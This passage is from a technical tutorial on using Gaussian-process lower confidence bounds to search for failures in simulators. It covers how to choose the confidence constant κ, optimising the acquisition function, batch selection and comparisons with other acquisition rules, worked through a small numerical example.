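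This argument assumes that scores lie within κσ of their predictions, and a small κ makes that assumption easy to violate. With κ = 0.1 the rule chose x = 0.6, where σ is zero, and the inequality then implies that no candidate can score below 0.3. But if the GP is right, the chance that the score at any one untested input lies within 0.1σ of its prediction is only 8%. The chance is 68% for κ = 1 and 95% for κ = 2. Strictly, the argument uses the assumption only at x* and x′, but the tester doesn't know where x* is, so the theory assumes it everywhere, which requires a larger κ than a single input would.

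The inequality also allows a lot of exploration before σ becomes small. Uncertainty is greatest far from the existing runs. In a box-shaped search space, that usually means the corners, and a box with six variables has 64 of them. In *How Many Initial Points Does Bayesian Optimization Need?*, Cheon, Odgers and colleagues (2026) observed searches that tested one corner after another in their first runs, although the optimum was well inside the box. These searches used expected improvement, another acquisition rule, but a confidence bound with κ = 2 was also sensitive to the number of starting inputs.

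They also counted the total runs, including the starting ones, needed to find the optimum on a three-variable grid of 1,331 inputs. The average was 94 with one starting input, 76 with 16 and 81 with 35. On a second problem, with four variables, the best number of starting inputs was about three. Two starting inputs per variable falls between these results, which gives some support for using it as a default. Their data also suggest that starting with too few inputs adds more runs than starting with somewhat too many. Spreading the starting inputs evenly instead of drawing them at random reduced the total by 1.4 to 2 runs on the four-variable problem. Runs at the corners are less wasteful in failure search than in these tests, because many benchmark requirements fail at such extreme values.

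### Finding the lowest bound

Step 3 is itself an optimisation problem, and when the inputs are continuous, no formula gives the solution. Solving it takes only the GP's predictions, so it needs no new test runs. After 200 runs, computing σ(x) at one input takes on the order of 200² = 40,000 arithmetic operations, so a computer can evaluate the bound at a thousand inputs in well under a second.

The bound usually has many local minima, so a downhill search can miss the lowest one. If x can take any value from 0 to 1 in the worked example with κ = 1, the bound has a minimum of −0.196 near x = 0.43 and another of −0.197 near 0.82, separated by a peak of 0.300 at the tested input 0.6. It also has a third, much shallower minimum at x = 0. A downhill search that starts at 0.5 ends near 0.43, and one that starts at 0.1 ends at 0. Only a start to the right of 0.6 leads to the lowest value. The search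 with κ = 1 chose 0.4 earlier because none of the four candidates was near 0.82.

Cox and John avoided the problem by computing the bound at every point of a fine grid. Jones and colleagues point out that this is practical only in one or two dimensions. A grid with 101 positions per variable has about 10,000 points for two variables and about a trillion for six.

DIRECT, short for "dividing rectangles", chooses where to evaluate the bound more selectively. It evaluates the bound at the centre of the search space, cuts the space into smaller boxes, evaluates their centres, and keeps dividing the boxes that are large or have a low value. It needs no derivatives and gives the same answer every time. Brochu and colleagues use it partly because they can stop it at any time and take the best point so far. This is useful when the simulator is about to become free and the tester needs a point to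 run next.

The other common method is gradient descent from several starting points. Software can compute the bound's gradient even if the tested system has none. The search in *Bayesian Optimization on Function Spaces via Sparse RKHS Manifolds* (2026) evaluates 1,024 spread-out guesses, keeps the 16 best and improves each with L-BFGS-B, a standard gradient method that respects the limits on the inputs. Drawing the guesses differently had a visible effect in the early rounds but no consistent effect later. *Maximizing Reliability with Bayesian Optimization* (2026) describes how BoTorch, a widely used software library, selects starting points partly at random, favouring good values, so that they don't all lead to the same local minimum. If the tester combines separate GPs through minimum and maximum, the combined bound has kinks that can cause problems for a gradient method, and DIRECT or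 a large random sample is safer.

The argument for the rule depends on finding the exact minimum, which none of these methods guarantees within a fixed time. With a small error, the argument still limits the regret. If the bound at the chosen input is ε above the lowest bound, the second step loses ε and the regret is at most 2κσ(x′) + ε. In the example, choosing 0.43 instead of 0.82 gives an ε of less than 0.001, which is negligible compared with a 2κσ of more than 1.

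Kim, Liu and Chen (2025), in *Bayesian Optimization with Inexact Acquisition*, analyze how such errors affect a whole search. In every round, they shift the acquisition values to make them positive, then divide the value reached by the best possible value. They add up how far these ratios fall below 1. If this sum grows slowly enough compared with the number of runs, the average regret still goes to zero. The inner search can therefore be inaccurate at first, as long as it improves.

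Their second result covers the crudest method, which is to draw random inputs and take the one with the best bound. They prove that drawing t random inputs in round t is enough. Earlier theory for a related rule required a number that grows like t²ᵈ, where d is the number of variables. With six variables, t²ᵈ is already a trillion in round 10.

However, the guarantee is weak for a search of realistic length. The random draws add a term to the average regret, and after T runs with d variables this term shrinks only like T^(−1/d), up to logarithmic factors. With six variables, halving it takes 64 times as many runs. The experiments are more useful to a tester. Kim and colleagues drew 100t random inputs in round t, far more than the theorem requires, and compared this method with L-BFGS-B and two other local methods on six test functions with two to six variables. Over 20 repeats, the cumulative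 regret with random draws was about the same as with the local methods or lower, and random drawing was among the fastest methods. It also did well when tuning 11 settings of a machine-learning model.

Other evidence is less favourable to random draws. In the benchmarks of *mlr3mbo* (2026), an R package, stronger inner optimisation helped more often than not. The two findings may differ because of the test problems or how much effort the competing methods were allowed. When each run takes minutes, saving a second on choosing the input makes little sense. The tester can draw a few thousand random inputs and run gradient descent from the best ten or twenty, which takes almost no time by comparison. Random draws alone are reasonable when runs are short or the bound has kinks.

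### Several runs at once

A tester with ten copies of the simulator can do ten runs in the time of one. If each run takes five minutes, 200 runs take almost 17 hours one at a time, or 100 minutes in batches of ten. But the tester then has to choose all ten inputs in a batch before seeing any of their scores.

Applying the rule ten times without new data gives the same input each time. Taking the ten inputs with the lowest bounds is hardly better, because the bound varies smoothly and most of these inputs are close to the one with the lowest bound. In the worked example with κ = 1 and a grid in steps of 0.01, the two lowest bounds are at 0.82 and 0.81.

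In *Parallelizing Exploration–Exploitation Tradeoffs with Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, Desautels, Krause and Burdick (2012) use the fact that σ(x) depends on which inputs were run, not on their scores. Their method, GP-BUCB, chooses the first input as usual. It then recomputes σ as if that run had finished, leaves μ unchanged, and chooses the second input with the new bound, repeating until the batch is full. On the grid, this gives 0.82 and then 0.42. With the original four candidates, it gives 0.4 and then 1.0 for κ = 1, and 1.0 and then 0.4 for κ = 2. These match the two rounds from before, because leaving μ unchanged amounts to assuming that the first run will return its predicted score. Since the two tests run in parallel, their order doesn't matter, and both values of κ give the same batch.

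The same method works when runs take different amounts of time. Whenever a simulator becomes free, the tester updates σ to account for all runs still in progress and chooses one new input, instead of waiting for the slowest run.

The spacing of inputs within a batch depends on the model. *Efficient Conditioning* (2026) shows that with a GP, each pretended result discourages further choices within a distance proportional to the length-scale. When a neural network or a random forest replaced the GP in the paper's two-variable illustration, the batch collapsed onto a single location. A GP's batch can also bunch up if the fitted length-scale is far too short.

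GP-BUCB has a theoretical drawback. After a few pretended runs, σ is smaller than the real data justify, so the interval μ(x) ± κσ(x) may no longer contain the true score, and the 2κσ argument fails. Desautels and colleagues show that pretended runs can shrink σ by at most a factor of e^I, where I is the information those runs would provide, and they compensate by multiplying κ by an upper limit on this factor. For a single pending run at x = 0.4 with a noise standard deviation of 0.1, the factor is 0.593/0.099, or about 6, so κ = 1 would have to become κ = 6. Without noise, no finite factor is large enough.

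Starting with a phase of pure exploration can keep the factor small, but the phase must be longer for larger batches. Takeno and Iwazaki (2026), in *Improved Regret Analysis for Parallel Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, note that such a phase is often ineffective in practice. They prove a guarantee without it, but for Thompson sampling rather than for confidence bounds. Thompson sampling draws a random function from the GP and runs the input that is best under that function.

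Desautels and colleagues tested GP-BUCB with batches of ten and repeated each experiment 100 times. On artificial functions with one variable, GP-BUCB fell behind the one-at-a-time search during the first batch and then caught up, while repeating the best input and taking the top ten both did poorly. On data about electrical stimulation of the spinal cord in injured rats, GP-BUCB found the best pair of electrodes in about 40 of 100 repeats, compared with only 18 for the one-at-a-time search. Desautels and colleagues attribute this difference to the first batch, which had to spread out because no scores were available yet. A one-at-a-time search might get the same benefit by beginning with more starting inputs.

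Batches can also waste runs in failure search. If the first of ten inputs fails, the other nine have already been run. This hardly matters when time is scarce and the simulators would otherwise stand idle. When each run costs money or wears out a physical robot, a tester who needs only one counterexample does better with small batches or single runs.

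## Choosing the confidence constant

Published choices of the constant κ differ by more than a factor of ten. The standard theory gives values between about 4 and 7 for modest problems, while practitioners mostly use values between 0.4 and 3. Some papers write κ, the multiplier of σ(x), as √β and others write it as β, so "β = 4" can mean κ = 2 or κ = 4. All values below are given as κ.

### The value that the proof requires

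The argument that limits an input's regret to 2κσ(x) assumes that every score lies within κσ(x) of its prediction. Srinivas and colleagues choose κ so that this holds at all inputs and in all rounds with probability at least 1 − δ. They assume that the score function is a random draw from the GP, with the right kernel and noise level, and that the tester picks from a finite set D of |D| inputs. The derivation takes four steps:

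1. At one input in one round, f(x) has a normal distribution with mean μ(x) and standard deviation σ(x). A standard normal variable exceeds a positive number c with probability at most ½e^(−c²/2). Counting both directions, the score lies more than κσ(x) from its prediction with probability at most e^(−κ²/2).
2. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities (the union bound). The probability of a miss at any of the |D| inputs is therefore at most |D|e^(−κ²/2).
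3. The same risk arises in every round, so the rounds have to share the total δ. Round t gets a share of 6δ/(π²t²). These shares add up to δ because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6.
4. Setting |D|e^(−κ²/2) equal to round t's share and solving for κ² gives

κ² = 2 log(|D|t²π²/6δ).

With 1,000 inputs and δ = 0.1, κ is 4.4 in round 1 and 6.2 in round 100. It grows because the proof covers an unlimited number of rounds. A tester who knows the search will last 200 rounds can split δ equally among them, which gives κ² = 2 log(200|D|/δ) and a constant κ of 5.4.

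The formula also depends on how finely the tester divides the input space. For the robot arm's six variables, 11 positions per variable make about 1.8 million inputs, and κ rises from 5.9 in round 1 to 7.5 in round 200. For a continuous box with d variables and sides of length r, Srinivas and colleagues use a grid that gets finer in every round:

κ² = 2 log(2π²t²/3δ) + 2d log(t²dbr√(log(4da/δ))).

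The constants a and b limit how steep the GP's random functions can be. With six variables and a, b and r all set to 1, κ is 6.3 in round 1 and 13.7 in round 200. These values are optimistically low, because b = 1 requires a length-scale longer than the box is wide. The result also excludes very rough kernels such as the Matérn 1/2.

With κ this large, the search is almost pure exploration. In the worked example with four candidates, the predicted scores differ by at most 0.61, but at κ = 4.4 the difference in uncertainty between x = 0.4 and x = 1.0 contributes 1.75 to the gap between their bounds.

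Srinivas and colleagues found the theoretical value too large in their experiments. They drew random functions of one variable from a GP with length-scale 0.2, on 1,000 inputs, and ran 30 repeats of 1,000 rounds each. The search did better when they divided κ² by 5, which makes κ about 2.0 in round 1 and 2.8 in round 100. These functions satisfied the theory's assumptions exactly, so the improvement can't be due to a poor model.

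### When the score is a fixed function

A trained network's score is not a random draw from a GP. A second branch of the theory therefore treats f as fixed but unknown, and assumes a limit on its roughness instead. Cai, Gomes and Scarlett (2021), in *Lenient Regret and Good-Action Identification in Gaussian Process Bandits*, give the usual formula for this case:

κ = B + σₙλ^(−1/2) √(2(γ + ln(1/δ))).

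- B is an upper limit on the RKHS norm of f, a measure of how rough f is relative to the kernel. If the prior mean isn't zero, the limit applies to f − m.
- σₙ is the standard deviation of the noise in the simulator's scores.
- λ is the noise variance that the GP assumes. If it is correct, σₙλ^(−1/2) equals 1.
- γ is the maximum information gain, the most that the runs made so far could have revealed about f if the tester had placed them as well as possible.
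- δ is the accepted probability that the bounds fail at any input in any round.

The formula assumes a kernel with k(x, x) of at most 1, so the scores need rescaling first. *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits* (2017) has almost the same formula, with 1 added to γ.

For a weighted sum of kernel functions, Σ aᵢk(x, xᵢ), the squared norm is the sum of aᵢaⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all pairs i and j. Sharp changes over a short distance require large weights of opposite sign, which make the norm large.

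B is rarely known because test runs only provide a lower limit on the norm. Without noise, any function that passes through the observed scores has a norm of at least √((y − m)ᵀK⁻¹(y − m)). For the two runs in the worked example, with scores of 0.6 at x = 0.2 and 0.3 at x = 0.6, this limit is 0.76. It rises to 1.03 if the function also drops to zero at x = 0.4, and to 6.4 if it instead drops to zero at x = 0.61, right beside a passing run. Both drops are consistent with the two runs, but a tester who sets B = 3 rules out the one at x = 0.61 by assumption.

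For a simulator without noise, σₙ is zero and the formula reduces to κ = B. With κ = 2, the guarantee then applies only if the norm is at most 2. Srinivas and colleagues suggest guessing a limit on the norm and doubling it when it proves too low. A score outside μ(x) ± κσ(x) shows that the guess was too low, but the guess may still be too low if no such score appears.

The tester can compute the information gain before running any test. A set of runs with covariance table K has information gain ½ log det(I + K/σₙ²), and γ is the largest value that any set of the same size can reach. Suppose the prior standard deviation is 1, the noise standard deviation is 0.1 and the tester has done 100 runs. If the length-scale is so long that every input has nearly the same score, γ is 4.6. If it is so short that no run is informative about any other, γ is 231. With δ = 0.1, κ is B + 3.7 in the first case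 and B + 21.6 in the second. For a real kernel, the tester can simulate pure exploration and divide its information gain by 0.63 to get an upper limit on γ.

Later work has reduced these values. The original formula of Srinivas and colleagues for fixed functions contains the term 300γ log³(t/δ), which puts κ above 90 in the first round of the same example. *Tighter Confidence Bounds for Sequential Kernel Regression* (2024) proves a bound that is always tighter than the formula Cai and colleagues use. *On Improved Regret Bounds in Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Noise* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) shows that for a single input at a single time, B + √(2 log(1/δ)) is enough if the noise is normal and the GP has the right noise variance. For δ = 0.05, that is B + 2.4, though the tester still has to supply B.

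### What the regret bounds say

Information gain limits how long a search can keep choosing uncertain inputs, because each such run uses up some of the information available. Combining this with the 2κσ(x) limit, Srinivas and colleagues prove that the cumulative regret after T runs is at most

√(8Tκ²γ / log(1 + 1/σₙ²)),

with probability at least 1 − δ, where κ and γ take their values at T. For the squared exponential kernel, γ grows only like a power of log T. The average regret therefore goes to zero, and the best score found approaches the lowest score that exists.

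The guarantee is weak for a realistic number of runs. With 200 runs, 1,000 inputs, δ = 0.1 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1, the formula only limits the average regret to 1.3 prior standard deviations, even with the smallest γ that any kernel can have. If the average score and the prior standard deviation are both 1, a search could satisfy this bound and still miss a deep failure.

Cai and colleagues study a version of regret closer to failure search, in which any input within Δ of the best value counts as good enough. If the lowest score is −Δ, every such input is a counterexample. They bound the number of runs that miss by a multiple of κ²γ/Δ², so a failure half as deep can take roughly four times as many runs. A larger κ also weakens this guarantee, if the smaller κ would still have given valid bounds.

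*Improved Regret Bounds for Gaussian Process Upper Confidence Bound in Bayesian Optimization* (Iwazaki, 2025) gives the most recent improvement for random functions. For the squared exponential kernel, it reduces the growth of the regret bound from √(T log^(d+2) T) to √(T log² T), where d is the number of variables and T is the number of runs. With six variables and 200 runs, the new expression is smaller by a factor of about 150, ignoring constant factors. Those constants depend on d, the length-scale and the gap between the best and second-best optimum, and their size is unknown.

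The proof relies on the search gradually concentrating its runs around the optimum. Such runs provide much less information than γ allows, so the old limit was too pessimistic. For Matérn kernels, Iwazaki proves roughly √T growth if 2ν + d ≤ ν², where ν is the kernel's smoothness and d is the number of variables. The popular Matérn 5/2 kernel meets this condition only when d = 1.

For fixed functions and the squared exponential kernel, Wang and colleagues compare successive upper bounds on regret. With six variables, these bounds grow like √T times a power of log T, and that power has fallen from 8.5 to 7 and then to 4. A known lower bound has a power of 3. For Matérn-type kernels, *On the Suboptimality of GP-UCB under Polynomial Effective Optimism* (2023) proves a lower bound for GP-UCB itself by constructing functions with several possible narrow bumps, which the search must rule out one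 by one. A narrow region of failure in an otherwise safe space is hard to find for the same reason.

Many simulators have no noise, which makes the information gain infinite and the limit above useless. Iwazaki proves in *Gaussian Process Upper Confidence Bound Achieves Nearly-Optimal Regret* that, for the squared exponential and sufficiently smooth Matérn kernels, the cumulative regret without noise can stay below a constant however long the search runs.

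These results give a tester no reason to change κ. The √T result improves only the analysis and keeps the schedule of Srinivas and colleagues. The smaller values for fixed functions depend on B, which the tester would have to guess.

### The values people use

Ramezani and colleagues use κ = √(0.125 log(2j + 1)), where j is the number of simulations. κ is 0.37 at j = 1 and 0.81 at j = 100, and it reaches 1 only at j = 1,490. They call the best value of κ an open question.

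General-purpose software uses somewhat larger values. In versions released up to 2024, the defaults were 1.96 in scikit-optimize and 2.576 in bayes_opt, the multipliers for 95% and 99% intervals. BoTorch had no default and took β = κ² as input, so a user who wanted κ = 2 had to enter 4. Defaults can change, so it is worth checking the installed version. *Bgolearn* (2026), a package for materials discovery, has a default of 1, recommends values from 1 to 3, and describes 2 as aggressive exploration.

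One cause of the gap between theory and practice is that the union bound treats neighbouring inputs as separate risks, although their scores are nearly the same. Srinivas and colleagues' experiment has 1,000 inputs between 0 and 1 and a length-scale of 0.2. For a single round with δ = 0.1, the union bound gives κ = 4.3. Rice's formula, a standard result on how often a smooth random function crosses a given level, shows that κ = 2.4 is enough before any run.

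The guarantee also requires every interval to be correct in every round, which is more than the tester needs. A wrong interval in a safe region rarely affects the search, and wrong intervals do harm mainly when they keep the search away from the failures until the runs are used up. Regret theory describes what happens as the number of runs grows without limit, but a tester with 200 runs may never make up for the runs used on early exploration.

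A small κ only weights uncertainty, though, and doesn't give a high-confidence interval. Even if the GP is right, the interval μ(x) ± 0.37σ(x) contains the true score only 29% of the time.

### Constants that change during the search

A schedule that increases the confidence constant over time protects the search from getting stuck after a misleading result. Suppose the tester has two unrelated conditions, A and B, with average scores of 0.3 and −0.1. The prior mean and standard deviation are both 1, and the noise standard deviation is 0.5. The only run at B happened to return 0.9, so B's predicted score is 0.92 with a standard deviation of 0.45.

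With κ = 1, B's lower bound is 0.47. As runs at A accumulate, A's bound settles near 0.3, so the search keeps choosing A and probably never finds the failure. With κ = √(log t), the search would return to B after roughly 25 runs. The schedule of Ramezani and colleagues also grows without limit, but the search would take more than two million runs to return to B.

Takeno, Inatsu and Karasuyama (2024), in *Regret Analysis for Randomized Gaussian Process Upper Confidence Bound*, prove that this problem can occur. They construct a case with finitely many inputs in which a constant κ makes the expected cumulative regret grow in proportion to the number of runs, so the average regret never goes to zero.

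The drawback of a growing κ is that the search keeps returning to poor regions. κσ(x) eventually outweighs even a very high predicted score, unless σ(x) is zero. De Freitas, Smola and Zoghi (2012), in *Exponential Regret Bounds for Gaussian Process Bandits with Deterministic Observations*, point out that the search will eventually try every point of a finite grid. They avoid this by discarding regions whose bounds show that they can't contain the optimum. Cai and colleagues compared the two approaches on a grid of 2,500 inputs. The method that discarded regions stopped choosing poor inputs by about run 700, while GP-UCB still occasionally chose one.

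Discarding regions is risky when the tester has to estimate the kernel, because an early mistake can permanently exclude the failures from the search. For most searches of a few hundred runs, a slowly growing κ is safer, and the extra visits use little of the run budget. When Cai and colleagues tested searches for a single input past a threshold, they used κ = √(log t) for GP-UCB, which is 1.5 at run 10 and 2.1 at run 100.

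Drawing κ at random in each round is another way to avoid steady growth. Takeno, Inatsu and Karasuyama (2023), in *Randomized Gaussian Process Upper Confidence Bound with Tighter Bayesian Regret Bounds*, introduced a version with the rule

κ² = 2 log(|D|/2) + Z,

where Z is a random number from an exponential distribution with mean 2. The idea is to take the value that one round needs for a one-sided bound, κ² = 2 log(|D|/2δ), and draw δ itself at random between 0 and 1. Most draws give a moderate κ and a few give a large one, which occasionally sends the search to a neglected region.

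For a finite set of inputs, drawing κ at random from a suitable distribution gives a guarantee on the expected regret without κ having to grow over time. But κ is still large, and with 1,000 inputs it never falls below 3.5. For a continuous box, the theoretical formula still grows with t. *Bayesian Optimization of Robustness Measures under Input Uncertainty* (2025) also warns that the result depends strongly on the problem, the definition of regret and the sampling distribution. A tester who draws κ between 0.5 and 3 may get some of the practical benefit, but not the guarantee.

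*Sharper Regret Bounds for Time-Varying Gaussian Process Bandits with Constant Exploration* (2026) proves regret bounds with a constant κ by limiting the total effect of the rounds in which the confidence bounds fail. Its results are for functions that change over time, so they do not directly apply to a fixed network.

Adjusting κ from the data is less developed. *GIT-BO* (2025), which replaces the GP with a pretrained neural network, leaves automatic adjustment to future work. The simplest approach is to measure the model's prediction errors on held-out runs and adjust κ accordingly, as in the procedure below.

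### Experiments that vary κ

*BoLT* (2026), a benchmark built from expensive tasks in language-model development, compares several fixed values of κ with a growing schedule on two tasks. It uses the notation of Srinivas and colleagues, in which β is κ². On both tasks, κ = 1 made faster early progress than larger values but tended to stall at worse solutions. The growing schedule beat every fixed value on hyperparameter tuning. On the other task the differences were small, and fixed values of about 1.4 to 2.2 were competitive.

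The schedule in this comparison replaced the number of inputs in the theorem's formula with the number of variables, which makes κ smaller. With six variables and δ = 0.1, for example, the modified formula gives κ = 3.0 in round 1 and 5.3 in round 100. Its success on one task is therefore evidence for increasing κ over the rounds, but not for the theorem's values.

GIT-BO got its best average ranks with κ between about 1.86 and 1.96, and larger values led to too much exploration. Its model is not a GP, so its σ(x) may be larger or smaller than a GP's on the same data, and the best κ for a GP may be different.

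*BoGrape* (2025) searched for molecules with κ = 1, κ = 1.96 and a schedule that rises from 2.5 at step 1 to 4.6 at step 50. The three performed similarly over ten repeats of 50 iterations. A badly chosen κ therefore doesn't always matter, at least in short searches.

*Exploring Exploration in Bayesian Optimization* (Papenmeier, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) measured how much the search explores at different values of κ by computing the length of the shortest round trip through all tested inputs, which is longer when the inputs are more spread out. On four synthetic functions with two to eight variables, the trip became longer as κ rose from 0.32 to 1 and then to 2.2. A κ of 1 was among the best-performing choices both on these functions and on more realistic problems with up to 180 variables. The best methods tended to explore less than average, though not as little as possible.

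These results support starting values between 1 and 2, and give little support for 0.37 or 6. But apart from the threshold searches of Cai and colleagues, the experiments measured how good the best result was, not how soon the search crossed a fixed threshold. A value that is slightly worse at finding the exact minimum could still be better at finding a first failure.

### A procedure for choosing κ

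1. **Standardise the scores.** Subtract the average of the starting scores and divide by their standard deviation, then move the failure line in the same way. If the starting scores have an average of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 0.6, the line moves from 0 to −2. This matters because κ multiplies σ(x), which has the units of the score. If scores vary by thousands but the software assumes a prior standard deviation of 1, even κ = 3 leads to almost no exploration. With very few starting runs, the tester should set the average and spread from knowledge of the score instead.

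2. **Choose a starting value from the distance to the failure line.** In an unexplored region, the standardised lower bound is −κ. If the line is at −2, a κ above 2 keeps every unexplored region below the line. Until the first failure, no tested input in a noise-free search can have a bound that low, so the search can't settle on a passing input while such a region remains. With κ = 1, a single standardised score below −1 is enough to exclude all remote regions for as long as the model's settings stay the same. Rarer failures therefore call for a larger κ. If scores are normally distributed and 0.6% of inputs fail, as for the robot arm, the line is at about −2.5.

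3. **Adjust for the goal and the budget.** A tester who wants one counterexample and has fewer than about ten runs per variable can start at 1, because there aren't enough runs to explore most of the space anyway. With more runs, or when the goal is the worst failure, 2 is a better start, and 2 to 3 suits rare failures or a search for several kinds. These figures are rules of thumb based on the experiments above. If step 2 gives a value well above 3, the score or the prior standard deviation probably needs another look. A tester with several simulators can also give each one a different κ.

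4. **Check the model on held-out runs.** Leaving out one starting run at a time doesn't require refitting the model. With C = K + σₙ²I, the error for run i, in units of its predicted standard deviation, is

   zᵢ = [C⁻¹(y − m)]ᵢ / √([C⁻¹]ᵢᵢ).

If the model is right, about 95% of the z values lie between −2 and 2. If the errors are also independent, four or more of 20 values would fall outside that range only about 1% of the time. If the root mean square of z is 1.5, the model's uncertainty is too small, and κ = 2 acts like κ = 1.3. The tester should first try a better kernel or length-scale, then multiply κ by 1.5 if that doesn't fix the problem. This check works best on evenly spread starting inputs, because later runs cluster together and are easy to predict from one another.

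5. **Watch for too little exploration.** The main sign is a series of runs within a small fraction of a length-scale of earlier ones, with no improvement in the score, while σ(x) remains close to its prior value elsewhere. The tester can also compute which input has the lowest μ(x). If the search picks nearly the same input for several rounds without finding lower scores, κ should go up by about half.

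6. **Watch for too much exploration.** Here the search picks the input with the largest σ(x) round after round, often at one corner after another, even though some earlier runs came close to failing. Papenmeier and colleagues suggest a further check: if the shortest round trip through the tested inputs is longer than for the same number of random inputs, the search explores too much. The tester should then reduce κ by about a third and check again after ten more runs.

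## How the rule compares with other acquisition rules

The lower confidence bound (LCB) is one of several formulas that turn a Gaussian process's predictions into a next input. Most of the others use the same μ(x) and σ(x) but have no constant like κ. In the earlier example with four candidates, the predicted scores after two runs, with standard deviations in parentheses, were 0.412 (0.593) at x = 0.4, 0.300 (0) at x = 0.6, 0.406 (0.464) at x = 0.7 and 0.911 (0.991) at x = 1.0. The lowest score so far was the 0.3 at x = 0.6. The LCB chose x = 0.6 for κ = 0.1, x = 0.4 for κ = 1 and x = 1.0 for κ = 2.

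### The rival formulas

Probability of improvement (PI) picks the input that is most likely to score below a target τ:

PI(x) = Φ((τ − μ(x)) / σ(x)).

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization* (2026) credits the rule to Harold Kushner, who published it in 1964.

The usual target is the lowest score so far, which works badly in the example. If x can take any value, PI is highest just to the left of 0.6. A run there has about a 53% chance of scoring below 0.3, but the improvement would be minute, so the search would move in tiny steps. With a target of zero, inputs right beside a passing run have almost no chance of scoring below the target. Among the four candidates, the rule then picks x = 0.4, where the probability of a failure is 24%.

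Expected improvement (EI) also takes the size of the improvement into account. Let b be the lowest score so far and u = (b − μ(x))/σ(x). The rule picks the input with the largest value of

EI(x) = (b − μ(x)) Φ(u) + σ(x) φ(u),

where φ is the standard normal density. This is the average amount by which the next score would fall below b, with any higher score counting as zero. EI also picks 0.4, but it ranks 1.0 second, while PI with a target of zero ranks 0.7 second. A run at 1.0 is less likely to help, but it could help by much more.

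Stenger and colleagues warn that EI needs care when scores are noisy, partly because b, the lowest score so far, can come from a single unlucky run. If a condition with an average score of 0.3 returns −0.2 once, b becomes −0.2, and EI undervalues every condition that could realistically score 0.1. LCB avoids this problem because its formula doesn't contain b.

Thompson sampling, introduced earlier as a way to fill batches, draws a random function from the GP and runs the input where that function is lowest. With a finite list of candidates, this takes one draw from the joint normal distribution of the function's values at those candidates. In the example, it picks 0.4 in about 35% of draws, 0.7 in 27%, 0.6 in 21% and 1.0 in 17%. Picking 0.6 would waste a run because that input has already been tested, but this happens only because the list is so short. If x is continuous, a smooth random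 function almost never has its minimum exactly at a tested input.

Thompson sampling picks x = 0.7 in 27% of draws, while LCB never picks it at any κ. LCB, PI and EI evaluate each input separately, but Thompson sampling uses the correlations between inputs. Given the two runs, the scores at 0.4 and 0.7 have a correlation of −0.62. A function that slopes down towards the tested point at 0.6 tends to keep falling beyond it, so draws with a high score at 0.4 often have a low score at 0.7.

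Entropy-based rules choose the run that should provide the most information about the minimum. Shahrooei and colleagues used one of them, entropy search, to falsify learning-based controllers. The current predictions imply a probability distribution over where the minimum x* lies, and its entropy H measures how uncertain that location is. The rule picks the input with the largest expected reduction,

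H(x* | data) − E[H(x* | data and the score at x)],

where the expectation E averages over the scores that the run might return. In the example, the four Thompson percentages are exactly this distribution. Its entropy is 1.95 bits, close to the maximum of 2 bits for four options, so the tester still knows very little about which candidate is worst. A run at 0.6 would reduce the entropy by nothing. Calculating the reduction for the other inputs requires simulating many possible scores, which makes entropy search harder to program than the other rules. A newer version, max-value entropy search, reduces uncertainty about the lowest score instead of its location.

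Pure uncertainty sampling is the pure exploration described earlier, and it picks x = 1.0. LCB approaches this choice as κ grows.

The straddle rule serves a different purpose, which is to map the boundary between passing and failing inputs. It picks the input with the largest value of

κσ(x) − |μ(x)|,

usually with κ = 1.96. Such an input combines a prediction close to zero with high uncertainty, so the tester can't yet tell on which side of the boundary it lies. Ramezani and colleagues describe a related rule from reliability engineering, which minimises |μ(x)|/σ(x). The two can behave differently. The ratio is zero wherever the predicted score is exactly zero, even if σ(x) is tiny and a run would provide almost no information.

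The table lists the values for the four candidates, with the input each rule selects in bold. It also includes the expected depth below zero, a version of EI that replaces b with zero.

| Rule | x = 0.4 | x = 0.6 | x = 0.7 | x = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PI, target zero | **0.24** | 0 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| EI, below 0.3 | **0.185** | 0 | 0.137 | 0.163 |
| Expected depth below zero | 0.085 | 0 | 0.049 | **0.096** |
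| Thompson sampling, chance of selection | **35%** | 21% | 27% | 17% |
| Uncertainty σ(x) | 0.593 | 0 | 0.464 | **0.991** |
| Straddle, κ = 1.96 | 0.75 | −0.30 | 0.50 | **1.03** |

### Two exact links to the confidence bound

PI with a target of zero always picks the same input as LCB with some value of κ. Since Φ is an increasing function, maximising Φ(−μ(x)/σ(x)) means minimising μ(x)/σ(x). Let κ* be the smallest value of this ratio among the untested inputs. Then μ(x) − κ*σ(x) is never below zero and equals zero only where the ratio is smallest, so that input has the lowest bound when κ = κ*. In the example, κ* is 0.412/0.593, or about 0.7, and the four bounds are 0, 0.300, 0.083 and 0.222.

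PI with a target of zero thus works like a confidence bound with a constant that adjusts automatically. If the run at 0.4 returns its predicted score, the smallest remaining ratio is 0.92, at x = 1.0, so κ* rises and the search moves to the far end of the range. Far from all runs, the ratio equals the prior mean divided by the prior standard deviation. This is 1 in the example, so κ* can't exceed 1 while some region remains unexplored. If the failure line lay two standard deviations below the average score, the limit would be 2.

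Other targets τ work the same way, with κ* as the smallest value of (μ(x) − τ)/σ(x). A lower target makes the search explore more. In the example, setting τ = −1 gives κ* = 1.93 and moves the choice from 0.4 to 1.0.

PI and LCB are sensitive to different errors in the model. If every σ(x) is too small by the same factor, the ranking by μ(x)/σ(x) stays the same, so PI with a target of zero makes the same choice. LCB's choice may change, because the error has the same effect as reducing κ. If every μ(x) is too high by the same amount, PI's choice may change but LCB's doesn't, so a tester who uses PI has to set the prior mean with particular care. With a prior mean of zero, PI gives every unexplored input a 50% chance of failing, and the search keeps testing remote corners of the input space until the model predicts a score below zero somewhere.

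The straddle rule and the lower confidence bound rank inputs identically wherever the predicted score μ(x) is positive, provided they use the same κ. There, |μ(x)| equals μ(x), so the straddle value is the lower confidence bound with its sign changed. Before the search has found a failure, predicted scores are usually positive everywhere, so switching between the rules makes no difference.

LCB and the straddle rule start to choose different inputs once the model predicts failures. Suppose one input has a predicted score of −0.4 and another has 0.05, both with a standard deviation of 0.1. With κ = 2, the lower bounds are −0.6 and −0.15, and LCB selects the first input because its bound is lower. The straddle values are −0.2 and 0.15, and the straddle rule selects the second input, which has the higher value because its predicted score is closer to the failure threshold of 0.

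### Why finding any failure is a different problem

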